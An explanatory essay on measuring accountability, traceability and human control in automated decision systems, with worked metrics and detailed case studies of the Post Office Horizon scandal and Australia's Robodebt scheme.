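# Measuring accountability, traceability and control in automated decision systems

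## What accountability, traceability and control mean, and how each can be measured

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or produces a score or recommendation that somebody uses to make one. Public bodies use such systems in welfare, housing and immigration, and companies use them in lending and hiring. Some systems learn patterns from past cases (machine learning), while others apply fixed rules that a clerk could in principle work through on paper. Organisations usually accept a system if it meets technical targets for accuracy, speed and cost savings. A system can meet all of these targets even when nobody can explain a particular decision, work out afterwards how it was made, or change it when it is wrong. Such a system lacks accountability, traceability and human control. People use these three terms loosely, so each needs a definition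 before anyone can measure it.

### The decision pipeline and the performance specification

Software that only advises counts as an automated decision system, as it does in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021). This definition is wider than the one in the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose stricter rules cover only decisions that involve no human and have legal or similarly serious effects. The wider definition makes sense because a caseworker who sees "high risk" on a screen and clicks "confirm" has taken part in the decision but may have added nothing to it.

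When a woman applies for a benefit, she fills in a form and the agency pulls her earnings from a tax database. Software converts this information into the fields that its rules or model can use, then outputs a refusal. A caseworker confirms or replaces that output, the agency sends her a letter, and she may complain or appeal. The decision pipeline includes all of these steps, not just the software. The refusal may be wrong because the tax record belongs to somebody with the same name, because the model gives the wrong weight to a gap in employment, or because the caseworker had too little time to review it properly. It may then stay wrong because the letter didn't make clear what she could contest.

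Cobbe and colleagues extend the chain in both directions, from commissioning (defining the problem, assessing the likely impact, buying the product) through model building and everyday decision-making to investigation (audit and disclosure). They do so because faults often start outside the model, in the purpose somebody chose for it or in an assumption nobody checked, so an explanation of the model's inner workings may miss most of what matters. They take this approach from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public decision generally examines how it was made, not whether the outcome was right. It asks whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether the facts were accurate. A reviewer can ask the same questions about an automated decision by looking at the model's inputs and outputs, without understanding the model itself.

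The performance specification is the set of technical targets a system must meet for the buyer to accept it, such as accuracy, speed, uptime, consistency or savings. These are reasonable targets, but accuracy means agreement with a set of reference answers, which are assumed to be correct. If those answers rest on a mistaken reading of the law, software that repeats the mistake every time scores 100%. Accuracy is also an average over many cases, so a high score doesn't help a claimant whose own case was decided wrongly. A specification can be technically complete and still have no target for whether she can find out why her case was decided that way, or whether anyone at the agency can do something about it.

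### Accountability: who answers to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor is an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens expects the actor's account to contain explanation and justification, particularly after a failure, and not only data.

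Scholars dispute whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions does, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He uses the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective at getting people redress. Many audit offices similarly expose mismanagement and rely on parliament to apply the pressure.

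Transparency alone does not make an agency accountable, because the agency can publish its source code without any specific forum being required to examine it.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separates the mechanism just described from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in an official who seems open and responsible. The virtue is hard to measure because people disagree about what it requires. For the mechanism, we can at least establish who owes the account, to whom, about what, and what can happen next.

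An organisation can be accountable to one forum and not to another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites researchers who found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a benefits agency could report to its ministry every quarter while claimants have no body to hear them. Lechterman also notes that accountability involves checking conduct against a standard but cannot supply the standard. If nobody has settled how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, a forum can obtain a full account of an agency's decisions and still have little basis for judging them.

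An investigator assesses an accountability relation by recording whether each of Bovens's elements is present or absent, not by calculating a percentage. Bovens includes a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions among the possible consequences, so an investigator can also count how many wrong decisions complaints or appeals correct.

### Traceability: whether an outsider can rebuild the decision

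Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a particular decision was made and who was involved. Without it, an actor called to account can only tell the forum how the system is supposed to work. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a broader requirement, which is to establish how a system worked, how its makers built it and for what purpose, and to connect those records to the goals of governance.

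An investigator needs two sorts of records, which *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) calls records from a system and records about it. She needs records from the system, such as logs of inputs, user actions and results, to find out why a particular claim failed. To find out why the agency thought it sensible to automate refusals, she needs records about the system, such as risk assessments, test data and staff manuals.

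*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes traceability, which is whether someone can reconstruct how the pipeline used its data, from explainability, which is whether someone can interpret a model's decisions. A system can have either without the other. For example, a three-line eligibility rule is easy to explain, but if the agency has since overwritten the income figure it used for a decision in March, nobody can trace that decision.

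A complete trace does not show that the decision was justified, either. The software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items, such as a requirement and its test. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) acknowledges that such definitions already partly address justification, but finds that none of the instruments it examined determines whether a justification exists. For example, a log can show that a named caseworker approved a refusal at 10:42 without recording her reasons.

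Some traceability gaps arise from how staff use a system's output, and better logging inside the model would not close them. A practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" at his organisation, where users copied AI-generated content into their work with no trace of its origin.

Measuring traceability requires deciding what counts as a successful reconstruction of a decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) proposes levels for AI agents, meaning software that acts in several steps. At level L1, one can recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order. At L2, one can also rerun a step with a different action while holding the randomness in the rest of the sequence fixed, which is necessary to establish which component caused the result. At L3, people can also attribute and contest the decision.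 According to the paper, most monitoring tools already provide L1, but no provision of the EU's AI Act requires L2. The levels require that an auditor be able to check the reconstruction from the record, without access to the system. The same condition applies to a simple benefit decision.

### Human control: four conditions

Human control means that a person has the authority, information, time and competence to change a decision. A reviewer who lacks any one of these may be unable to use the others. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, warns that an organisation cannot escape the GDPR's rules by fabricating human involvement. The involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An override button alone does not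 give a reviewer authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff who work under a throughput target, and that their training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

All four conditions failed together in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Its advisers had formal authority to override the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the advisers had too many cases and too little training. The display made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because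 they feared scrutiny from above.

Not everyone lists the same four. EDPS follows Sterz and colleagues (2024) in requiring a means to intervene, access to information, agency and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer tries to reduce the risk to the people concerned. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists time and expertise separately and suggests, for instance, a maximum workload per shift. An auditor can observe what reviewers do but not their intentions, so the evidence for control has to include changes that reviewers made when a change was right.

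### Four rates

Each of the following is a simple fraction. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's output in a particular case.

```
override rate       = outputs that reviewers replace
                      / all outputs

catch rate          = wrong outputs that reviewers replace with right ones
                      / all wrong outputs

reconstruction rate = sampled past decisions that an outsider can rebuild from the records
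                      / all sampled decisions

correction rate     = wrong final decisions that complaint or appeal later puts right
                      / all wrong final decisions
```

The override and catch rates help measure human control, the reconstruction rate helps measure traceability, and the correction rate helps show whether accountability extends to individual cases.

An agency that logs its overrides can calculate the override rate in minutes, but this rate is the hardest of these measures to interpret. A low rate is consistent with excellent software or with reviewers who approve everything without checking, while a high rate may come from vigilant reviewers or careless ones. The EDPS treats a constant need for intervention as a sign that the system was not fit to deploy. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about high correction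 rates in human review and recommends reading actual cases alongside the metrics. The catch rate is much closer to what people mean by oversight, but its denominator is hard to estimate because somebody has to find out which outputs were wrong.

### An invented benefits system

Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions, each of which either grants or refuses a claim, and 500 of its outputs are wrong. Reviewers override 100 outputs, correcting 40 that were wrong and reversing 60 that were right. That leaves 500 − 40 + 60 = 520 wrong final decisions, so accuracy is 9,480 / 10,000 = 94.8%, above the 94% the contract requires.

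The system meets its specification, though it would have done slightly better without reviewers, at 95%. The override rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. The catch rate is 40 / 500, or 8%, so the reviewers missed 460 wrong outputs.

An auditor draws 100 decisions at random and tries to reconstruct each one from the records. She succeeds with 62, a reconstruction rate of 62%, though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 71%. The agency can state the outcomes of the other 38 decisions but cannot show how it reached them.

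Appeals corrected 26 of the 520 wrong decisions, a correction rate of 5%. If only 30 people with wrong decisions appealed, the agency could instead report a more flattering success rate of 87% (26 of 30). *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them. Some of the 520 wrong decisions will also be mistaken grants, which recipients hardly ever appeal.

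Could one have worked out any of this from the 94.8%? Write *E* for the number of wrong outputs, *c* for those that reviewers put right and *h* for the right outputs that they spoil. The number of wrong final decisions is *E* − *c* + *h*, and accuracy depends on that total alone. With *E* at 500, every combination in which *h* is 20 more than *c* gives the same accuracy:

| | Reviewers catch nothing | The invented case | Reviewers catch everything |
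|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs put right (*c*) | 0 | 40 | 500 |
| Right outputs spoiled (*h*) | 20 | 60 | 520 |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 1% | 10.2% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Wrong final decisions | 520 | 520 | 520 |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

An office like the one in the right-hand column is unlikely, but the accuracy figure does not rule it out. The formula for accuracy does not include the reconstruction rate, so accuracy would stay the same even if the agency deleted every record the day after each decision. The formula also leaves out the correction rate, because appeals come after the decisions that the specification measures. Counting the 26 corrections would raise accuracy only to 95.06%.

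The accuracy target caps wrong decisions at 600 in this contract, and a stricter target would mean fewer people with a reason to appeal. The target does not specify what happens to people who still have a reason to appeal.

### Catalogues of accountability metrics

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that the metrics work of NIST, the American standards institute, and of the OECD concentrated on models and had no measures for accountability. To fill this gap, their *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* derives eleven process metrics from 40 academic studies and 24 other documents. These metrics concern the procedures an organisation follows, for example whether it has defined who is responsible for each phase of a system's life. The catalogue also includes resource metrics, for the tools and frameworks that support a procedure, and product metrics, for the documents and other artefacts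 that result from it. It groups all of these under responsibility, auditability and redressability (remedy and compensation). *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) provides a longer list of 56 criteria for formal audits, arranged in a grid that crosses data, model, code and system with development, assessment, mitigation and assurance.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics mostly take a yes or a no, and they call the catalogue an initial step. A "no" can be very informative. For example, an agency with no appeal route is unlikely to have a high correction rate, which is clear without sampling its decisions. A "yes" is less informative because it rests on compliance evidence, meaning records which show that somebody carried out a required step, whether or not the step served its purpose. The invented benefits agency could answer yes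 to many such questions because it has reviewers with the power to override, keeps records and hears appeals, even though its reviewers miss 92% of the errors.

Staff may also adapt their behavior to what is recorded. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist the record-keeping that accountability rules impose on them. Where that happens, the number of completed steps could rise while the quality of review stays the same or falls.

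Evidence that a procedure works is different from evidence that it exists, and the EDPS checklist includes both. One item is whether the task description explicitly mentions that operators can override the system. Another has the organisation inject simulated anomalies and measure how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided that the exercise harms nobody. If an agency planted 50 wrong outputs and its reviewers corrected four, it could estimate its catch rate at 8%, at least for the kinds of error it planted.

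## The Post Office Horizon system: reliable overall, untraceable in the single case

Horizon is the computer system that Britain's Post Office uses to run its branches. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, designed it, and the Post Office introduced it nationwide in 2000. An online version followed in 2010 and a more robust one in 2017. Subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to use Horizon to account to the Post Office. For years the Post Office demanded money from them for losses that existed only in Horizon's figures, and it prosecuted many of them.

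Horizon was an accounting program. The Post Office used its figures to work out what subpostmasters owed, so Horizon was an automated decision system in the broad sense, even though the Post Office made the accusations itself. The fullest account of how Horizon worked is *Bates v Post Office* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court judgment in a claim by 587 subpostmasters against the company.

### From a shortfall on screen to a debt

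A customer could pay an electricity bill, collect a pension and buy stamps in one visit. Horizon recorded each item and supported later settlement with the company or department concerned. At the end of each four- or five-week trading period, the subpostmaster compared the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts Horizon had calculated. If Horizon's figure was higher, the branch had a shortfall.

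The contract obliged the subpostmaster to "make good" a shortfall, which meant paying it. A subpostmaster could ask for time, and the Post Office could then deduct the money from their pay over 12 months. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, and its chief architect, Mr Godeseth, testified that this was a deliberate design choice. A subpostmaster who disagreed could ring a helpline, which might pass the problem to Fujitsu's support team. If a shortfall went unpaid, the Post Office could suspend the subpostmaster, end the contract or prosecute.

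The Post Office's investigations could be cursory. One claimant, Mrs Stubbs, never saw the outcome of any investigation into her shortfalls, although the Post Office had promised her MP a full one. According to *Post Office Group Litigation*, an earlier High Court judgment in the same dispute, the investigation seemed to consist of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

The Post Office maintained throughout that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. After a BBC documentary in August 2015, it told subpostmasters there was no evidence that computer faults had made money go missing. At trial, its barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be hit by lightning than to lose money to a Horizon bug. Internal documents show less confidence. In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point response to a blog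 post about a Horizon error. A colleague ordered an urgent review and called it off the same day. That month, the board approved a strategy paper that described the company's IT as not fit for purpose.

### What the logs recorded and who could read them

Horizon kept a great many records, but the people who needed them most could see the least.

| Record | What it showed | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
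| Audit store | Every keystroke at the branch counter | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request |
| Management data, such as a system called Credence | Transactions, but not all keystrokes | The Post Office |
| Branch reports and logs | Transactions and events from the last 42 days (later 60) | The subpostmaster |
| Fujitsu's log of privileged access | Nothing before 2009, then only log-ons and log-offs until July 2015 | Fujitsu |

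Subpostmasters could print their own logs on till rolls. A Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long a busy branch's roll for one day would be.

The audit store was the best evidence of what had happened at a counter. Both sides' experts agreed that the Post Office did not consult the store's full contents before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. Fujitsu charged for requests above a certain number each year, and the sums discussed in court were hundreds of pounds per request. The parties could not agree on the exact charges, and Fraser made no finding on them, but he noted Post Office documents suggesting that the cost had discouraged some requests.

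The Post Office argued that checking the audit store every time would be disproportionate. It issued more than 100,000 transaction corrections (adjustments to a branch's account) in many of the years in question, and the claimants' expert conceded that checking all of them would be too slow and expensive. Fraser accepted this but held that the Post Office should consult the audit data whenever it was in dispute with a subpostmaster, and certainly before suspending or prosecuting one.

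In October 2012 somebody paid a £76.09 telephone bill at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire, and Credence data listed the subpostmaster as having then reversed the payment. The Post Office issued a correction and he paid the £76.09, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. If he had paid without disputing the correction, the Post Office would have kept money it was not owed and nobody would have known that Credence was wrong.

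### Changes that the records could not attribute

Some entries in branch accounts came from outside the branch. Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. This claim was highly controversial until shortly before the trial, when Fujitsu's witnesses accepted the evidence of a former employee, Mr Roll. Godeseth confirmed that a transaction inserted remotely would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

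Both experts agreed that anyone with a user role called APPSUP could do more or less anything to the data. Fujitsu's whole support team had this role for many years, although internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to. The auditors Ernst & Young reported weak controls in 2011, but Fujitsu did not promptly correct them. The claimants' expert counted 2,175 uses of the role between 2009 and 2019, or roughly one every working day, whether or not they altered an account. Fujitsu's witnesses described the access as support work, but they had not reviewed the logs in any detail. The logs could not have confirmed that description anyway, because they did not record what each user did.

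The Post Office's expert called the audit store the "gold standard" for branch accounts and explained that it was designed to contain only events that originated at the counter. Fraser agreed with this description, though he also listed gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store among the failures of Horizon's controls. To rule out a remote change, an investigator therefore also needed a record of what Fujitsu's staff had done. No such log existed for about the first nine years of Horizon, so even Fujitsu could not trace many of the system's accounts.

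### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, English courts admitted computer evidence only with proof that the computer had been working properly, as Harris (2025) explains for the law firm Olliers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set this requirement. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the end of the requirement to an act of 1999. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

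The presumption is rebuttable, and the prosecution still has to prove its case. But in practice a prosecutor could rely on Horizon's figure without first showing that Horizon worked, while a defendant who blamed the system had to find evidence of a fault, which was in Fujitsu's audit store and its files on known errors. Fraser found that subpostmasters could not identify the causes of shortfalls from the reports available to them. Even a well-funded group action struggled to get the records. Fujitsu disclosed 5,000 of its entries on known errors in September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

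In the version quoted in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025), the presumption is that the computer was operating correctly "at the material time". A good general record cannot establish that a system was working correctly at a particular moment, so the presumption took the place of the missing logs. Their absence then counted against the subpostmaster, who had no control over what Fujitsu recorded.

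### Two experts, working in opposite directions

The claimants' expert, Mr Coyne, started from individual incidents. He and his team searched about 7,500 of Fujitsu's incident tickets and known-error entries for faults that could change a branch's accounts. The Post Office's expert, Dr Worden, examined roughly a tenth as many. He started from the system's design and asked how often it could plausibly go wrong.

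Worden supported his view with a calculation. The experts agreed that Horizon had produced about 3 million sets of branch accounts. Using a known fault, the Suspense Account bug, as his measure, Worden estimated how often a bug of that size would affect a given branch in a given month. He concluded that Horizon would need to contain about 50,000 such bugs for a claimant's monthly accounts to have even a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. He argued that no commercial system could go live with that many bugs, so the accounts of any branch in any month were overwhelmingly likely to be correct.

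Fraser rejected this as "wholly flawed". The calculation assumed that bugs affected branches at random, but one bug appeared to have affected only the relatively few outreach branches, and another affected only foreign exchange transactions. It also treated the claimants as a random sample of subpostmasters, although they had joined the case because they had unexplained shortfalls. Finally, it relied on Horizon's "good in-service record over 18 years", which was what the court had to decide.

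The data were also poor. Fujitsu's staff tended to attribute problems to user error unless somebody could rule that out, and they sometimes closed tickets as user error when the ticket itself showed otherwise. Fujitsu kept no full count of the bugs that subpostmasters had reported, so there was no sound error rate to start from. Worden also overlooked the Post Office's suspense account when he reasoned that money lost to small bugs would have to turn up somewhere else. The Post Office used that account to hold surpluses it could not attribute to anyone, and after three years it could credit them to its own profits.

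Fraser's main objection would stand even if the data had been perfect. He imagined a "bug X" that causes a shortfall in one branch on one occasion. Whether that subpostmaster owes the money does not depend on the millions of other accounts in which bug X never appeared. The court has to look at that branch in that period, weigh the evidence for and against the bug, and decide what probably caused the discrepancy.

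By the end of the trial, Worden himself accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser found more, and concluded that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the robustness of the 2010 version was questionable. The experts agreed that the 2017 version was relatively robust. Fraser left the actual losses of individual claimants to later trials. The company agreed to pay the group £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

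### Why 99.99% accuracy does not settle a case

Fraser added that he would not have permitted a statistician to give evidence, because statistical analysis did not help with the questions before him. This seems too strong, since Worden had used arithmetic to answer the wrong question, and a statistician could have explained why it was the wrong one.

In a hypothetical example, Horizon corrupts 1 in 10,000 of 600,000 branch accounts. For simplicity, each of the 60 corrupted accounts shows a shortfall that never happened. The other 599,940 accounts are correct, so the system is 99.99% accurate. If 60 of those correct accounts show real losses, the Post Office sees 120 shortfalls, and half of them are false.

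Worden's calculation concerned the chance that an account picked at random is wrong, which is 0.01% in this example. But the Post Office did not pick accounts at random. It pursued subpostmasters whose accounts showed a shortfall, and in that group the chance of a false figure is 50%, or 5,000 times higher. With *F* false shortfalls and *R* real ones, the share that is false is *F* / (*F* + *R*), and it changes a great deal with *R*:

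| Real losses (*R*) | False shortfalls (*F*) | Share of shortfalls that are false | Accounts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 60 | 60 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 600 | 60 | 9% | 99.99% |
| 6,000 | 60 | 1% | 99.99% |

The fewer real losses there are, the more likely it is that a given shortfall was caused by the computer. A presumption that the computer is right would therefore do the most harm to a group of unusually careful and honest subpostmasters. Making Horizon ten times more reliable would help, but with 60 real losses, 6 of 66 shortfalls (about 9%) would still be false, which is a lot of doubt to ignore in a criminal trial. Even a real loss doesn't prove theft, since the subpostmaster may have given a customer too much change.

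Nobody knew *R* for the real Horizon, and finding it would have required investigating shortfalls one by one. Fraser reached a similar position without using algebra. To decide whether Horizon was extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls, he started with a branch that had an unexplained shortfall and asked whether Horizon might have caused it. For 2000 to 2017, he found a material risk that it had.

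Aggregate figures can still help to find faults. The value of corrections relating to the National Lottery fell from about £22.8 million in 2007 to under £1 million in 2012, the year in which the Post Office introduced an automatic feed of lottery sales into Horizon. Fraser took this as a sign that a deficiency in Horizon, not carelessness by subpostmasters, had caused the earlier errors. That evidence is weakened by the fact that the figure had already fallen to £4.5 million by 2011. Even so, an investigator can use a breakdown like this to decide where to look, which is not possible with an overall accuracy rate.

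### The inquiry and the law since 2025

In July 2025, a public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to subpostmasters and compensation. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM describes the 1,000 as prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 did not end in conviction. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what they suffered, and said around 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

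In the same volume, Williams was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon was capable of error. Yet the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He has left detailed conclusions about blame to the remaining five volumes. In his July 2026 *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, he announced that he would publish these together and was still "some months away" from finishing. He had sent warning letters to the people and institutions criticised in Volumes 2 and 3, who have a right to respond before publication.

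Criminal accountability is further off. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported in 2026 that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. The police aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but warned that they could miss that date by up to five years unless they had nearly twice as many investigators.

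The presumption about computers appears to still be in force. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on it between January and April 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, responded that both the presumption and the older rule it replaced, section 69, were outdated. Section 69 would not necessarily have helped at the Post Office, because a witness could have honestly testified that Horizon was generally working well and still known nothing about one branch in one month. By September 2026 the ministry had marked the call for evidence as closed, and no change in the law seems to have followed.

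### The test that would have exposed the gap

With a blind attribution test, the Post Office could have discovered in the early 2000s that its records were inadequate, even without knowing about any bugs. A Fujitsu engineer would remotely insert a few transactions into the accounts of a test branch, while a clerk entered others at the counter. An outsider who did not know which were which would then use the audit data and any access logs to try to identify who made each entry.

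Before 2009, she would have had no access log, and an inserted transaction could look exactly like one the clerk had entered. Between 2009 and July 2015, she could have learned that an engineer was logged on at the time, but not what the engineer did. She would have failed in either period, and a company that saw her fail could not reasonably have told a court that the subpostmaster must have made an entry.

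An auditor could also have drawn 100 shortfalls that subpostmasters contested, obtained the full audit data for each, and tried to rebuild the accounts line by line. At hundreds of pounds per request, the data would have cost tens of thousands. She would have learned what share of the accounts could be rebuilt, and any mismatch with Credence would have revealed errors like the one at Lepton. Contested shortfalls are a better place to start than random accounts, since nearly all random accounts would reconcile and the result would look reassuring.

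Neither test can establish who took missing money. A perfect record of keystrokes shows that a clerk entered £200, but not whether the customer handed over £200 or £20. The planted entries test only the routes the engineer uses, but Fujitsu's staff could change data through several powerful roles. The access log would also have to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration leaves a trace, because a log that the same staff can edit would prove little.

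## Robodebt: a debt scheme judged by savings while its legal basis went unexamined

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover welfare payments the government believed it had overpaid. It compared the earnings people had declared to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and demanded money when the two didn't match. The scheme applied the same faulty calculation to a great many people, and anyone who knew the formula could repeat it, whereas investigators of Horizon had to examine one account at a time because its faults affected particular branches at particular times.

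The Department of Human Services, later renamed Services Australia, operated the scheme and paid benefits through its agency Centrelink. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later examined both departments. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the inquiry's findings chapter by chapter.

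### From a tax record to a debt

The law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, so many recipients with part-time or casual jobs had to declare their income fortnightly. The tax office held only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that the department spread this total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's true income. If the average was higher than the declared income, the recipient had to explain the difference. Anyone who didn't reply, or whose explanation the department rejected, received a debt and a 10% "recovery fee". The department could then cut their current benefit, take their tax refund or send debt collectors.

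Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her shifts and claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Her employer keeps her on its books, so the tax record shows A$26,000 for the full year. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly declared no income.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The woman was entitled to the full A$600, so she owes nothing. But with an income of A$1,000, her benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment is 13 × 450 = A$5,850, and the fee adds A$585.

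Now compare her with a man who earns A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and falsely declares zero in the 13 when he claims benefit:

| | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Declared earnings per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$0 |
| Annual total in the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Calculated overpayment | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
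| True overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department's data on these two people are identical, so better software could not have told them apart. Somebody had to check payslips or bank statements. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but an expert who reported to the Royal Commission pointed out on Austaxpolicy that many recipients' earnings vary, particularly those of students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. The errors also tend to go against recipients, because people usually claim benefits when they are earning less than normal.

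Staff had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. When data matching revealed a discrepancy, a compliance officer reviewed the most suspicious files and often asked the recipient and the employer for details. Robodebt removed that review. An Ombudsman's report, quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), found that the online system had "effectively shifted complex fact finding" to the individual.

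In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond to the department, far more than the budget process had assumed. Human Services described averaging as a "last resort", but from mid-2017 to mid-2020 it used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts. In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, brought back a manual step before averaging. This could help only if staff used it to find out what a person had really earned, because applying the same formula by hand would produce the same debt.

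### What the targets left out

The idea for Robodebt came from Human Services' compliance branch, whose staff were under pressure in 2014 to carry out more reviews. Ministers wanted savings from the welfare budget, and the scheme was expected to produce them. The Royal Commission concluded that the department's focus on "savings and numbers" meant stopping the scheme was never an option.

A savings target includes false debts as well as real ones. The woman's A$5,850 would count towards it just as the man's would, at least until somebody cancelled her debt. A volume target has the same flaw, and it also rewards a department for skipping the slow work of obtaining payslips.

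The department publicly reported that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured errors, because a recipient could be given a debt simply for not replying. If 60 out of 100 recipients had failed to reply, as in the pilot, and each had received a debt, then 60 of the 80 debts would have resulted from not replying, and nobody could have said how many of those 60 people owed anything.

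Human Services found in its own 2014 analysis that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated manually. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result was a clear reason to ask whether an average could prove a debt, and the department went ahead anyway. The scheme also missed its savings target. Human Services had overestimated the number and size of the debts, and had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

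### The legal advice that Cabinet did not see

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that calculating debts by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 their colleagues repeated the objection to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a senior official there, sent it to two of his staff with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed from the draft briefing for the minister every mention of averaging and of the need for new legislation.

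Social Services restored the statement that the law would have to change to the briefing that Scott Morrison, then its minister, signed in February 2015. The briefing did not make clear that averaging was the reason. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March left out averaging and said that there would be no change to how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. Ministers could have asked Parliament to change the law, but most had no reason to think it was necessary.

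Warnings from lower-ranking staff also had little effect. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (head) of Human Services, but it was never sent to her. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with supervisors in 2016 and emailed Campbell directly in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

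### How two Ombudsman's reports missed the legal question

By January 2017 the public was loudly criticising the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an investigation. Human Services still had no legal advice on averaging as the scheme used it. Its acting secretary requested it, but the Royal Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

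Social Services at first withheld its 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. It also obtained a second opinion from one of the same lawyers, who now wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. On 1 March it sent both documents and falsely explained that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman therefore had the original warning but also an official reason to disregard it. The secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, added a letter saying that the scheme complied with the law. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any existed.

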